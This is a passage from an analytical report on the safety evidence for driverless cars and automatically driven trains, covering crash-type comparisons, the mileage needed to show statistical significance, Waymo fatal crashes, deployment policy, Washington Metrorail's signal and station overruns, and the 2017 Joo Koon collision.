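The mix of crash types can be compared without mileage data. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) used a large language model to sort the written accounts of crashes by type, and compared 576 driverless crashes in the federal reports from 2021 to 2024 with a national sample of police-reported human crashes, under several definitions of a reportable crash. This method can include every company that files reports, but it can't show whether any of them crashes more or less often than people.

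Two differences appeared under every definition. Crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path, typically a left turn in front of oncoming traffic, made up 0.23 to 0.46 times as large a share of driverless crashes as of human crashes. For single-vehicle crashes, the range was 0.19 to 0.56. The single-vehicle finding is firmer because the federal forms record impacts with fixed objects separately, so Jang could check the model's coding against them. Correcting the model's errors made the difference larger. Jang couldn't check turns across a path this way because the forms don't show which way the vehicles were heading.

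Jang also compared how often driverless cars struck another vehicle in rear-end crashes with how often they were struck. The ratio was 0.121 (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.23), or about one striking car for every eight struck. In crashes between two human drivers the ratio is 1, because every rear-end crash has one striking car and one struck car.

The ratio could also be low because driverless cars brake abruptly and people keep running into them, which would raise the number of times they are struck without any improvement in their own driving. Jang's data can't rule this out, but the IIHS study includes mileage, so the rate of each kind of crash can be checked separately. Per mile, Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle in front 91% less often than human drivers did, and were hit from behind 40% less often. The second figure is based on 13 crashes and could be due to chance, but it gives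 no sign that the cars are hit from behind more often than human drivers are.

The companies' written descriptions of crashes are also biased. In 26 crashes, the contact points recorded on the forms showed that the automated vehicle struck the other. From the descriptions, the language model identified the automated vehicle as the striking one in only 7 of those crashes, so Jang used the contact points for the ratio. Human readers may be harder to mislead, but Teoh and colleagues relied on the same kind of description to decide which vehicle struck the other.

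Treating every tow as a sign of a serious crash also overstates how serious automated vehicles' crashes are, because companies tow a car that can't resume driving itself, even if the damage is slight. Jang found 791 crashes in which only the automated vehicle was towed, and 159 in which the other vehicle was.

Empty cars bias the comparison in favor of driverless cars. A human-driven car always has at least one person in it who can get hurt, while about half of Waymo's reportable driverless crashes involved a car with nobody inside. Among the more serious crashes in Jang's data, 28% of the driverless ones injured someone, compared with 66% of the human ones. When Jang counted only driverless cars with passengers, the driverless share rose to 44%. Empty cars therefore account for about 42% of the gap between the two injury shares.

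That finding is about how severe crashes are, not how often they happen. Waymo points out that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and crashes with airbag deployments are down by the same 82% as injury crashes. An empty car also has no occupant to injure, so part of the benefit is real.

But Teoh and colleagues warn that the traffic added by empty trips could reduce or even reverse the safety benefit. At Waymo's current injury rate, the number of injury crashes would rise only if its cars drove more than five miles for every human-driven mile they replaced.

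### Insurance claims and newer cars

Insurance claims are another measure that doesn't depend on anyone calling the police. In studies led by the reinsurer Swiss Re in collaboration with Waymo, Di Lillo and colleagues counted third-party liability claims, in which someone outside the car seeks compensation. These claims reflect blame more closely than a count of all crashes does. Over 3.8 million driverless miles, the first study found 76% fewer property-damage claims than for human drivers, and no injury claims.

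The second comparison covered 25.3 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) reports nine claims for property damage and two for injuries, which were 88% and 92% below the human rates. Because there were only two injury claims, against about 25 expected, the reduction in injury claims could plausibly be anywhere from about 71% to 99%.

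In the second study, Waymo's cars also had 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims than human drivers in recent models, from 2018 to 2021. Newer cars therefore explain only a small part of the difference, which addresses the complaint that Waymo compares new cars full of safety equipment with old ones.

Jang's pricing paper addresses the harder problem of what an insurer should charge when a fleet moves to a new city. Roads and pedestrians differ from place to place, and each software update can suddenly change the risk. When a city has little data, insurers give its own record a weight between 0 and 1 and base the rest of the estimate on the whole portfolio. Jang's model gave weights of only 0.12 to 0.46 to Waymo's four main cities, which have about 116 million miles between them. Despite that total, any one software version still has a short record in any one city.

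An older study, Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024), matched 2,100 accidents involving automated and driver-assisted vehicles with 35,113 involving human-driven ones. As Jang summarises it, the study found accidents with automated vehicles less likely in most situations, but 5.25 times as frequent at dawn or dusk and 1.98 times as frequent when turning. It is a poor guide to driverless taxis because it mixed them with cars that a human had to supervise. It also compared accidents without accounting for how much each group drove in each condition. If the automated cars did more of their driving at dusk than the human drivers did, they would have more accidents at dusk even if they drove no worse.

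### Fleets without published mileage

The driverless crash rates above are essentially all Waymo's. The IIHS data include 41 reportable or possibly reportable driverless crashes involving Cruise vehicles, most of them in San Francisco, before the company stopped driverless operations in October 2023. Teoh and colleagues could not calculate Cruise's crash rate because they lacked matching mileage.

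Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, had 10 such crashes up to the end of 2024, none of them in driverless operation. This count can't be compared with the human crash rate without the number of miles the cars drove. Ten crashes in one million miles would be about two and a half times the human rate, while ten in ten million miles would be about a quarter of it.

Tesla's robotaxi service began in 2025, after the period that Teoh and colleagues studied. The federal crash reports can show what kinds of crashes its cars have, but calculating a crash rate would require driverless mileage for each city, counted separately from miles with an employee supervising. Tesla customers drive far more miles using its driver assistance, but those miles can't be used to calculate a driverless crash rate because they are all supervised.

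The American reports can't show how the driverless taxi services in Chinese cities compare with human drivers. That comparison would need Chinese crash records and mileage, matched by road and place in the same way. Waymo's results don't apply to these services either, because their cars use different software, sensors and rules for when to drive.

Jang excluded Waymo to test whether the pattern in rear-end crashes depended on it. The ratio of striking to being struck was 0.143, close to the overall figure, which suggests that other driverless cars also seldom run into the vehicle in front, but the interval ran from 0 to 0.45. A fleet with far too many crashes could still have the same ratio if other drivers caused most of them.

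Teoh and colleagues want NHTSA to require every company to report its mileage by month and location, with driverless and supervised miles listed separately. They also want one clear record per crash, because reading every account by hand won't remain practical. About two-thirds of the 2,450 incidents in Jang's collection happened after 2024, when the IIHS study ends.

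## How much driving it takes to prove safety, and when to deploy

Waymo doesn't publish a separate rate for fatal crashes, because its fleet hasn't driven far enough to show a statistically significant difference from human drivers. On American roads, about one person dies for every 90 million miles driven. A fleet can therefore drive millions of miles without a death and still be more dangerous than human drivers.

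### Driving without a death

Suppose a fleet's true death rate is a constant *λ* per mile and each death is independent of the others. Over *n* miles, the expected number of deaths is *λn*. The Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events, gives the probability of exactly *k* deaths:

P(*k*) = e^(−*λn*) × (*λn*)^*k* ÷ *k*!

The probability of no deaths is e^(−*λn*). To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this probability to 5% and solve for *λ*:

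*λ* = −ln(0.05) ÷ *n* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

If the true death rate were higher than this limit, a fleet would have less than a 1 in 20 chance of driving *n* miles without a death.

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the American research institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock did an equivalent calculation using the chance of getting through each mile safely. The American road death rate in 2013 was 1.09 per 100 million miles, and 3 divided by that rate is about 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

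The current rate gives almost the same answer. NHTSA (2026) estimates 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles for 2025, down from 1.19 in 2024. At the 2025 rate, the required distance is 272 million miles. NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) puts the rate for the first quarter of 2026 at 0.99, but first-quarter rates can be lower than the annual rate. In 2014, the rate was also 0.99 in the first quarter but 1.08 for the full year.

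### Proving a 20% improvement

If a fleet drove 272 million miles without a death, that would be evidence that it is no worse than average. Measuring a modest improvement takes much more driving, because the fleet will have some deaths and the number will depend partly on chance.

A fleet whose true death rate is 20% below the human rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, or 0.872, would have about 43 deaths over 5 billion miles, compared with about 54 for human drivers. The typical chance variation in a count is roughly its square root, which is 6.6 for the fleet. The gap of 11 deaths is about 1.645 times that, just enough to pass a one-sided test at 95% confidence. But the fleet's actual count is about as likely to be above 43 as below it, so a fleet this good would still fail the test about half the time.

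To give it an 80% chance of passing, Kalra and Paddock add a second term, 0.842:

*n* = *λ*(fleet) × [(1.645 + 0.842) ÷ (*λ*(human) − *λ*(fleet))]²

The required distance is 11.3 billion miles, over which the expected counts are 124 and 99. Because the formula divides by the square of the gap between the rates, a smaller improvement takes far more driving to prove. A 5% improvement would take 215 billion miles.

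Fleets have grown since 2016, but driving 11.3 billion miles would still take Waymo more than 50 years at its pace in the first half of 2026, when its total rose by roughly 100 million miles. The human death rate would also change during that time. It fell 37% between 1994 and 2013, from 1.73 to 1.09 per 100 million miles, and Kalra and Paddock attribute much of the decline to better vehicle design.

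They concluded that developers could not prove safety before release by test-driving alone, and suggested adding methods such as simulation, mathematical modelling and pilot studies. Manufacturers can test an ordinary part such as a curtain airbag in a laboratory because they can define the conditions it has to work in, but nobody can list all the conditions a car will meet on open roads.

### Fatal crashes involving Waymo's cars

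By June 2026 Waymo had driven 271.3 million driverless miles, almost exactly the distance in the zero-death calculation. But that calculation no longer applies, because Waymo's cars have been in fatal crashes.

Humanoid Liability's *Waymo 2025 Incident Tracker* lists a January 2025 crash in San Francisco as the first fatal crash involving a driverless vehicle. The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 had a safety driver aboard.

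The second Waymo case also happened in Tempe, in September 2025. An empty Waymo was turning right and had yielded to a pedestrian when a motorcyclist ran into the back of it. Less than a second later another vehicle struck the rider and drove off, according to the company's account in Boing Boing's *Waymo autonomous vehicle involved in fatal accident in Tempe, Arizona* (2025). The company's federal crash report, which appears in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2025), confirms that the Waymo was turning right and had no driver.

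Waymo's published data allow for at most one more fatal crash, because its category for serious-injury crashes includes deaths and contains only about three crashes up to June 2026. The true number of fatal crashes could be higher if Waymo was still waiting for a police report, or if a crash killed someone without anything touching its car.

In October 2025 a Waymo stopped in a lane of US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge after a routing error. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) describes how an SUV tried to pass the Waymo and hit a pickup truck, which fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two people complained of back pain. If they had died, Waymo's comparison with human drivers would have left the crash out, because neither vehicle touched the Waymo.

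When there have been deaths, the upper limit comes from the same Poisson formula. It is the rate at which the probabilities of every count from 0 to the number observed add up to 5%. The table gives this limit for 271.3 million miles.

| Fatal crashes | Observed rate per 100 million miles | 95% upper limit | Miles needed to bring the limit down to 1.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.10 | 272 million |
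| 1 | 0.37 | 1.75 | 431 million |
| 2 | 0.74 | 2.32 | 572 million |
| 3 | 1.11 | 2.86 | 705 million |

With two fatal crashes, then, the fleet's rate could be well below the national death rate or about twice as high.

Even that comparison is rough, because the national figure counts deaths, while the fleet's figure counts vehicles in fatal crashes. If a typical fatal crash killed one person and involved two vehicles, 1.10 deaths would correspond to 2.20 vehicles, and the fleet would look better. The national figure also includes motorcycle deaths and deaths on roads that Waymo seldom uses.

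In the Tempe crash, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. The same was true of 48 of the 78 driverless Waymo crashes that Understanding AI reviewed, all of which happened between August 2025 and March 2026 and caused an injury or set off an airbag. Anyone who leaves these crashes out of Waymo's count has to leave them out of the human count as well, because human drivers also get hit through no fault of their own, but national death rates don't separate them.

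The count may have risen since June. The Machine Record's *A car that had struck a pedestrian on Venice Boulevard* reports that in July a car in Los Angeles seriously injured a pedestrian, then crossed the road and hit a Waymo. Waymo classifies a crash by the worst injury to anyone in the whole sequence, so if the pedestrian died, this would be a fatal crash even though the Waymo never touched her.

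### Updates, new cities and serious injuries

The Poisson calculation assumes a constant rate, but a software update can change it overnight. Jang's insurance-pricing model also allows for a release that does well in one city and badly in another. For example, software trained mostly on Phoenix's streets might do worse at San Francisco's denser intersections.

Suppose a fleet has driven 250 million miles with old software and 20 million with a new release, all without a death. The upper limit on the new release's death rate is about 1.1 per 100 million miles if the old miles count in full, and 15 if they don't count at all. The right answer is probably in between, since most updates leave much of the system unchanged, but the crash count can't show where. The same problem arises in a new city. Waymo had driven 8.6 million miles in Atlanta by June 2026, and driving that far without a death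 would only rule out death rates above about 35 per 100 million miles.

Waymo combines data from different software releases, arguing that splitting it by release would leave too little data in each group to test. It uses a separate internal review to decide whether each new version is ready. A company could collect cleaner evidence by keeping its software fixed, but it would then have to leave known faults uncorrected.

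Measuring serious-injury crashes partly solves this problem because they are more common. Waymo's human benchmark is 0.21 per million miles, so a fleet would need to drive only about 14 million miles without one to show that its rate is lower. Waymo now drives that far in about a month, which may be soon enough to judge a single release. Over its whole record, Waymo's rate of these crashes is 95% below the benchmark.

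A rough calculation with an unmatched benchmark suggests that Waymo's cars have reduced fatal crashes by less than serious ones. At the national rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths over Waymo's distance, or been in about six fatal crashes if each death involved two vehicles. A 95% reduction would leave between 0.15 and 0.3 expected fatal crashes, and the chance of two or more would be only about 1% to 4%. One possible reason for the smaller reduction is that even a carefully driven car can do little about a speeding driver who runs into it.

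Waymo's researchers have also used simulation to estimate the effect on deaths. They reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and substituted their software for one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the driver who had to respond. The method can only test crashes that people have already had, so it misses any new kind that the software might cause.

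### Deploying early or waiting

If nobody can prove in advance that a fleet saves lives, regulators have to decide how much evidence is enough. In RAND's *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves compared allowing the sale of automated cars once they were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. They ran their model for 500 scenarios because nobody knew the right values for inputs such as when the cars would arrive, how quickly people would adopt them and how quickly the cars would improve.

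According to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*, early deployment never led to more deaths over 30 years than waiting in any scenario studied. At best, waiting led to a similar number of deaths, and at worst to over half a million more. Over 15 years, early deployment saved more lives than waiting in nearly all conditions.

RAND's *Estimating the Cost of Waiting for Nearly Perfect Automated Vehicles* explains that putting automated cars on the road sooner allows them to improve sooner. Much of the benefit of early deployment depends on this assumption. An estimated 36,640 people died on American roads in 2025. With that many deaths a year, automated cars would prevent about 370 if they drove 10% of all miles and were 10% safer. If they drove half of all miles and were 90% safer, they would prevent about 16,500. The large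 savings come later, so the case for starting early is much stronger if it brings those savings sooner.

The same arithmetic helps explain why public backlash is a serious objection. If anger over early crashes delayed the second situation by one year, it would cancel out 45 years of the first.

Backlash has already helped to end one fleet. According to Semafor's *Waymo strikes child in first reported human accident* (2026), regulators found discrepancies in how General Motors had reported a crash involving one of its Cruise cars, which contributed to the company's decision to close the project. The closure meant that Cruise's software could no longer improve through driving on the road. The case also suggests that a company's disclosures after a crash can matter as much as the crash, and a company can control those disclosures before its software is near-perfect.

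Another objection is that a national total doesn't show who bears the risk. A policy that saved 1,000 car occupants and killed 100 more motorcyclists would count as 900 lives saved, but motorcyclists would have good reason to oppose it. Waymo's injury crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists are all well below the benchmark, so its figures show no such trade. The objection is stronger when applied to geography, because if cars learn from their early mistakes, people in the first few cities face the worst version of the software before it is improved for everyone else.

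Those people haven't agreed to it, either. A pedestrian crossing in front of a driverless taxi hasn't accepted the risk by choosing to ride in it, as the passenger has. One reply is that pedestrians never agreed to share the road with drunk drivers, and that a safer car imposes less risk on them than the driver it replaces. That works well if the cars really are safer, but at RAND's threshold of 10%, nobody could know, because by Kalra and Paddock's own formula, confirming a 10% reduction in deaths would take about 51 billion miles of driving.

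A regulator could instead let a fleet grow in stages, as Kalra and Paddock recommend through pilot schemes and rules that change as evidence comes in. The first stage could require 14 million miles without a serious-injury crash. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would pass only 5% of the time, but one with half the risk would pass only 22% of the time. A fairer test would allow up to six such crashes in 60 million miles. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would then pass about 3% of the time, and one with half the risk would pass 56% of the time. However, more people would share the road with an unproven fleet for longer.

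## Safety records of automatically and manually driven trains

Crash rates for driverless cars come from fleets that are only a few years old. Railways have run automatic trains since the 1960s, but automatic and manual trains usually run on different lines, with different signals and stations. Washington's Metrorail has run both automatic and manual trains on the same tracks. It normally used automatic train operation (ATO) until the 2009 collision near Fort Totten, and then people drove the trains for 15 years. ATO returned to the Red Line on 15 December 2024, to the Green and Yellow lines on 23 May 2025 and to the Blue, Orange and Silver lines on 15 June 2025.

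Every train still has an operator, who makes announcements, watches the track and works the doors, according to The GW Hatchet, a student newspaper in Washington. The railway is therefore GoA2. It had automatic train protection (ATP) in both periods, so a before-and-after comparison can show the effect of software taking over from a human driver who already had ATP. It can't show how much ATP itself contributes, or what would happen with no staff on board.

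### Red signal overruns

*Safety & System Readiness Update* (2026), a board paper from WMATA, which runs Metrorail, claims that no train in automatic train operation (ATO) has passed a red signal since ATO went systemwide in June 2025. Sundaram's *Automatic Train Operations Update* (2025) reported no red-signal overruns on the Red Line in its first months of ATO, compared with three on the lines where people were still driving.

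A train at a red signal normally receives a speed command of 0 mph, and ATP stops it whether it is being driven manually or automatically. If a fault cuts off the speed commands, a controller first confirms that the track is clear up to a stated point. The operator can then enter stop-and-proceed mode, which allows up to 15 mph without speed commands. If that doesn't work, the controller may let the operator cut out ATP. In both cases the operator has to see the next red signal and stop. In February 2026 a train with ATP cut out passed a red signal near West Falls Church, and the Washington Metrorail Safety Commission (WMSC), the metro's regulator, found that the operator had exceeded the 15 mph limit.

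WMSC's *Red Signal Overrun at Brentwood Rail Yard* (2026) describes another case, from September 2025. An operator was moving an empty train from Greenbelt when it lost its speed commands. The controller allowed it to continue in stop-and-proceed mode to within 10 feet of a red signal near the yard. Most Metrorail signals are on the right of the track, but this one is on the left. The operator had learned this in training but forgot it. He or she watched the right-hand side and stopped 603 feet past the signal. Two signs on the platform the train had just left warn operators about the signal. The overrun caused no injuries or damage.

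ATO needs speed commands, so it couldn't have prevented this overrun. Metrorail doesn't use ATO in rail yards, on maintenance vehicles, in severe weather, when trains in both directions share one track, or where a signal has failed at a junction. People therefore drive in many of the situations where a train is most likely to pass a red signal, so comparing their overruns with ATO's record of none is unfair to them.

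In *Red Signal Overrun Events Presented at May 13 2025 Public Meeting* (2025), WMSC reviewed all 42 red signal overruns since January 2021. ATO could have prevented six of them, or 14%. Of the rest, 23 involved maintenance vehicles or happened in yards, and 13 happened on the main line in modes of operation that ATO doesn't support.

Metrorail had six overruns of this type in four years and four months, or about 1.4 a year. At that rate, if ATO made no difference, it would have about a one in four chance of getting through a year without one. By the formula for fleets without a death, Metrorail would need to go a little over two years without such an overrun, until about the summer of 2027, to show at 95% confidence that the rate had fallen.

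The way ATO works is stronger evidence than the count. ATO follows speed commands instead of reading signals, so it cannot overlook or forget a signal. But it depends on those commands being right. In June 2024, when people were driving all the trains, technicians incorrectly set up equipment they were testing near King Street station. As a result, a train received a command to travel at 55 mph as it passed a red signal. A train in ATO would have received the same command.

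### Station overruns

ATO has made another error much more common: the station overrun, in which a passenger train fails to stop within the platform. Most Metrorail trains are as long as the platforms, so even a small stopping error causes an overrun, and the train then leaves without opening its doors. WMATA's *Automatic Train Operations Update* (2025) gives the figures for the first months on the Red Line.

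| Period | Red Line in ATO | Manual driving, whole system |
|---|---|---|
| 15 December to 15 January | 84 | 24 |
| 16 January to 15 February | 69 | 24 |
| 16 February to 15 March | 46 | 25 |
| 16 March to 5 April | 13 | 17 |

The Red Line had 212 overruns in 674,249 stops, or about 3.1 per 10,000. Metrorail trains make about 1.15 million stops a month across all lines, which implies roughly 3.6 million manual stops over the same period and about 0.25 overruns per 10,000 manual stops. Trains in automatic train operation (ATO) therefore overran about 12 times as often per stop.

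The GW Hatchet compares about 220 Red Line overruns by April with 144 on the whole system in 2023. The 90 manual overruns in the table are equivalent to nearly 300 a year, about double the 2023 total, so ATO is probably not the only reason for the increase. Closer reporting could explain some of it.

The Green and Yellow lines, which changed over next, had fewer overruns at first. WTOP's *Metro's early tests of automated trains are positive* (2025) gives WMSC's count of 25 in their first ten days, compared with 40 in the Red Line's. Overruns rose again when the Blue, Orange and Silver lines switched. WMSC (2026), the regulator's annual report, lists 1,904 overruns for 2025, more than two-thirds of the safety events Metrorail reported that year. By June 2026 the average was 7.5 a day, up from 0.4 a day in 2023. That is about 2 per 10,000 stops, still a lower rate than in the Red Line's first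 months.

Stopping at a platform is fairly easy for a driver, who can see where the platform ends and brake harder if necessary. ATO relies on an antenna on the train to detect markers along the track, and a false detection can make the train stop in the wrong place. WMATA traced a cluster of 46 overruns at Judiciary Square station to false detections on its 7000-series railcars. A driver who misjudges one stop will probably get the next one right, but a fault in ATO can affect many trains until engineers correct it.

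Operators caused some of the overruns by pressing a button that cancels the next station stop. This is an error of shared control, because the computer makes the stop and a person can cancel it. WMSC asked for a schedule for disabling the button, and Metrorail had disabled it on its older railcars by May 2025. The remaining causes were harder to find. In June 2025, WMSC was still asking for more tests, according to Trains' *DC Metrorail still seeking cause of automated operation overruns* (2025).

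The regulator and the operator disagree about how much station overruns matter. In WTOP's *A warning for Metro about expanding automated train service*, WMSC engineer Paul Smith says the worst consequence would be a train hitting workers or equipment on the track. Passengers might also be unable to leave the train in an emergency. Metrorail replied that overruns are a reliability issue. WMATA says the fault at Judiciary Square was unrelated to ATP, which still keeps trains apart. It adds that two other metros it surveyed don't record overruns as safety events. Both have platforms two cars longer than their usual trains, which leaves more room for error.

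A single red signal overrun is usually much more dangerous than a single station overrun, because it can put a train in another train's path or on points set against it. In December 2024 a Metrorail operator on their first day of driving alone misunderstood a controller, passed a red signal and took an empty train 210 feet against the normal flow of traffic, towards another train on the same track. The controller noticed and stopped it. In Kuala Lumpur, however, two trains collided in May 2021 after staff failed to follow operating procedures and one train went the wrong way, according to The Star's *LRT crash* (2021). In Boston, a speeding light rail train passed a stop signal in October 2024 and derailed, and seven passengers went to hospital with minor injuries, according to Trains' *NTSB issues final report on 2024 MBTA Green Line derailment*.

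But Metrorail has 7.5 station overruns a day, about 2,600 more a year than in 2023, while ATO might prevent about 1.4 red signal overruns a year, based on WMSC's review. The two effects would cancel out if one red signal overrun were as dangerous as roughly 1,900 station overruns. That is plausible, because the track just beyond a platform is usually empty. It would be much less plausible if workers were often there. WMSC required extra protection for anyone working within 800 feet of the stopping point as a condition of extending ATO to the Green and Yellow lines.

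### The rise in red signal overruns in 2026

WMATA reports no red signal overruns in ATO, but overruns have become more frequent overall. Metrorail had 11 in 2025 and 11 in the first half of 2026. WMSC's *Rail Vehicle Operators Entering Stop-and-Proceed Mode Inspection* (2026) describes this as a "statistically higher rate" but gives only monthly averages and no statistical test. It also counts 12 overruns in 2025, based on Metrorail's database, rather than the 11 in the annual report.

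A simple test starts from the combined total. If the underlying rate never changed, each of the 22 overruns had a one in three chance of falling in the last six of the 18 months. The probability that 11 or more of them did is

P = Σ C(22, *k*) × (1/3)^*k* × (2/3)^(22−*k*), for *k* from 11 to 22

where C(22, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* overruns out of 22. This comes to 0.079, or about 8%. With 12 overruns in 2025 it is 11%. Neither figure meets the usual 5% standard. In April 2026 WMSC had called an increase "statistically significant" on the basis of six overruns in 98 days, and the same test gives 16% for that.

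One year is a short baseline, though. Extending it with WMSC's totals for earlier years strengthens the case for a real increase.

| Baseline | Overruns in baseline | Probability of 11 or more in the first half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 11 | 8% |
| 2023 to 2025 | 34 | 5% |
| 2021 to 2025 | 47 | 1.4% |

The longest baseline probably exaggerates the increase, because Metrorail may have had fewer trains that could pass a signal after WMSC ordered the 7000-series railcars out of service in October 2021. The 5% for 2023 to 2025 is a reasonable middle estimate, so a real increase is likely but not certain.

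If the increase is real, lack of practice may be one cause. Operators now do much less ordinary main-line driving, and may be worse at it when a fault forces them to take over. The timing is compatible with a gradual loss of skill. An immediate effect of the changeover should have appeared in the last eight months of 2025, when ATO was spreading to every line, but Metrorail had only five red signal overruns in that period, compared with six in the first four months of the year.

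Lost practice should affect the main line more than the yards, because operators have always driven manually in yards. Seven of the 11 overruns in 2025 were in yards, according to WMSC's *Red Signal Overrun Dulles Rail Yard* (2026). WMSC's mid-year inspection report doesn't give this breakdown for 2026, but the regulator places at least three of that year's overruns near passenger stations. These include the February case with ATP cut out and one near Huntington in March, in which the operator had entered stop-and-proceed mode without permission. Metrorail's own audits found that operators complied less than 90% of the time with the rules for trains without speed commands. WMSC gives no figure from before ATO returned, so it's unclear whether compliance has fallen, as the theory would predict.

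Some explanations for these mistakes predate the return of ATO. METRO Magazine's *WMATA report on running red lights calls for capping speeds, brighter bulbs* (2016) counts 88 red signal overruns from 2011 to October 2016, about 15 a year, when people drove every train. FTA's *Stop Signal Overrun Investigation* (2016) lists unfamiliar track, departures without speed commands and poor communication among its categories of overruns. All three appear again in WMSC's recent cases. WMSC's *Red Signal Overruns Presented at January 28 2025 Meeting* (2025) notes that, before ATO returned, WMSC had also found that Metrorail wasn't certifying its operators reliably. Since a 2022 audit, WMSC has required training to familiarise operators with each line and yard. This training was due in September 2025 and is now due in June 2027.

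The Brentwood operator's mistake could be due to lost practice or to long-standing gaps in training. Someone who drove past that signal every day would be less likely to forget where it was, but the operator was based on another line and might not have known it well even when trains were driven manually. To settle the question, Metrorail would have to publish its manual mileage on the main line and in yards, and say how recently each operator involved had driven manually. So far, gaps in training explain the known cases at least as well as lost practice does.

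### Separating protection from driverless operation

When a railway modernises, it often adds protection, automatic driving and driverless operation together, and the accident figures then combine their effects. If *R* is the accident rate on lines that are otherwise identical, the effects are

protection = *R*(driver without ATP) − *R*(driver with ATP)

automatic driving = *R*(driver with ATP) − *R*(ATO with ATP, staff aboard)

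removing staff = *R*(ATO with ATP, staff aboard) − *R*(ATO with ATP, nobody aboard)

A comparison between a new driverless metro and an old railway without ATP measures the combined effect of all three and of everything else that is newer about the metro.

After a train passes a red signal, investigators tend to ask for automatic protection, which railways can add while keeping their drivers. When a train passed two stop signals in New Zealand, chief investigator Louise Cook said that "too often there's nothing automatic to stop the train" (Transport Accident Investigation Commission, *train passes two stop signals exposes nationwide rail safety issue*). Canada's Transportation Safety Board renewed its call for enhanced train control after an empty passenger train passed a red signal in 2024 (Lassen, 2026, *TSB of Canada renews call for train control*).

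Positive train control (PTC), used on many main lines in the United States, brakes a train that is about to pass a stop signal or go too fast. An engineer, the American term for a train driver, still drives. Comparing accidents before and after PTC was installed could therefore show the effect of automatic protection without a change in who drives, but national accident totals are too crude for this. In the industry's figures since 2005, a period in which railways installed PTC, accidents from human factors fell by less than those caused by track defects, which PTC isn't designed to prevent. Better maintenance, new equipment or changes in traffic could have reduced both.

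A fair test of positive train control (PTC) would count only the accidents it is meant to prevent and compare their rate per train-mile on lines with and without it, before and after installation. Even this comparison could mislead, because PTC was installed mainly on passenger routes and busy freight routes, which differ from other lines in track, speeds and traffic.

Metrorail's record suggests that automatic driving has a small safety benefit on a railway that already has ATP. WMSC judged that ATO could have prevented only six of 42 red signal overruns, and the added station overruns offset some of that gain.

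Evidence on how removing onboard staff affects safety has to come from GoA4 metros, but no controlled comparison with staffed metros appears to exist. A low accident rate on GoA4 lines wouldn't be enough to establish that effect, because many of the lines are new and have fenced track and platform-edge doors. Most people killed on European railways are trespassers or level crossing users, so a line that keeps people off the track will have far fewer deaths with or without a driver.

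Suppose a metro has ten deaths a year, eight of them people who fell or climbed down from a platform. It installs platform doors and removes its drivers in the same year, and deaths fall to two. The doors alone could account for the entire 80% reduction, so the totals don't show whether automation made the metro safer. A better study would compare lines that had platform doors and automatic train protection (ATP) all along, some of which later removed staff from their trains, and adjust for passengers and train mileage. Collisions between trains are so rare on protected lines that the study would need to cover many metros over many years or count warning events such as doors opening on the wrong side.

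A fair comparison of automatically and manually driven trains would also have to count harm that staff might have prevented. UITP, the international association of public transport, has published lessons from its members on "spontaneous evacuations", in which passengers leave a GoA4 train without help from staff. Someone hurt while walking along a tunnel after leaving a stopped train wouldn't appear in a count of collisions and derailments.

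## Investigations of train control software that failed

Trains with automatic train protection (ATP) collide so rarely that investigations of single incidents show more about how ATP software fails than accident totals do. Three detailed investigations, from Singapore, Hong Kong and Wales, concern software that engineers wrote by hand to a specification. In each incident, trains kept running after they lost some of their protection, and the drivers and controllers did not know.

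### Joo Koon, Singapore, 2017

In 2017 Singapore was replacing the signalling on its East West Line. The old system divided the track into sections about 200 metres long and let one train at a time into each. The new one, a communications-based train control (CBTC) system made by Thales, keeps a protective zone around each train that moves with it. A new extension at the western end had only CBTC, so westbound trains switched to it at Pioneer station. East of Pioneer, CBTC ran in a passive mode, collecting data for engineers while the old signals controlled the trains. On 14 November Thales connected the passive part of CBTC to the active part for the first time.

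Land Transport Guru, a Singaporean enthusiast site, sets out what happened the next morning, following the findings of the Land Transport Authority (LTA):

1. At 5:38 a.m. a train left its depot with a fault in its onboard CBTC equipment. It couldn't communicate with the equipment beside the track, so it had no normal CBTC zone.
2. CBTC classed the train as a "non-communicating obstruction" and put a substitute zone around it.
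3. The train crossed a set of points called W210B, the only one that engineers had not yet fully adapted to CBTC. The system registered these points as permanently moving. The passive-mode software had no way of carrying the substitute zone across points in that state, so the zone disappeared.
4. For more than two hours the train carried passengers under the protection of the old signals.
5. At Pioneer the train switched to CBTC and lost the old protection as well. The driver found that it would move only in a restricted manual mode, at up to 18 km/h, and reported this at once. Controllers decided to empty the train at the next station, Joo Koon, and send it back to the depot.
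6. At 8:18 the train stopped at Joo Koon. The driver opened the platform doors with a manual switch, which also marked the platform track as occupied. The next train stopped about 36 metres away.
7. At 8:20 the driver closed the platform doors, which removed the marking. CBTC now had no record of a train at the platform, and the second train moved forward automatically. Ten seconds later it hit the first at about 16 km/h.

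The collision injured 37 people, including four staff, according to *Written Reply by Minister for Transport Khaw Boon Wan to Parliamentary Question* (2018). All had left hospital within a week. Stomp's *Joo Koon train collision* reports that the authorities first said, on the day of the collision, that the second train's equipment had treated the six-car train as a three-car one. The LTA later replaced that account, and the estimated gap between the trains was corrected from 10.6 metres to 36 using train logs. Giam (2017) pointed out in *LTA's explanation raises more questions than answers* that both CBTC zones had disappeared long before the collision.

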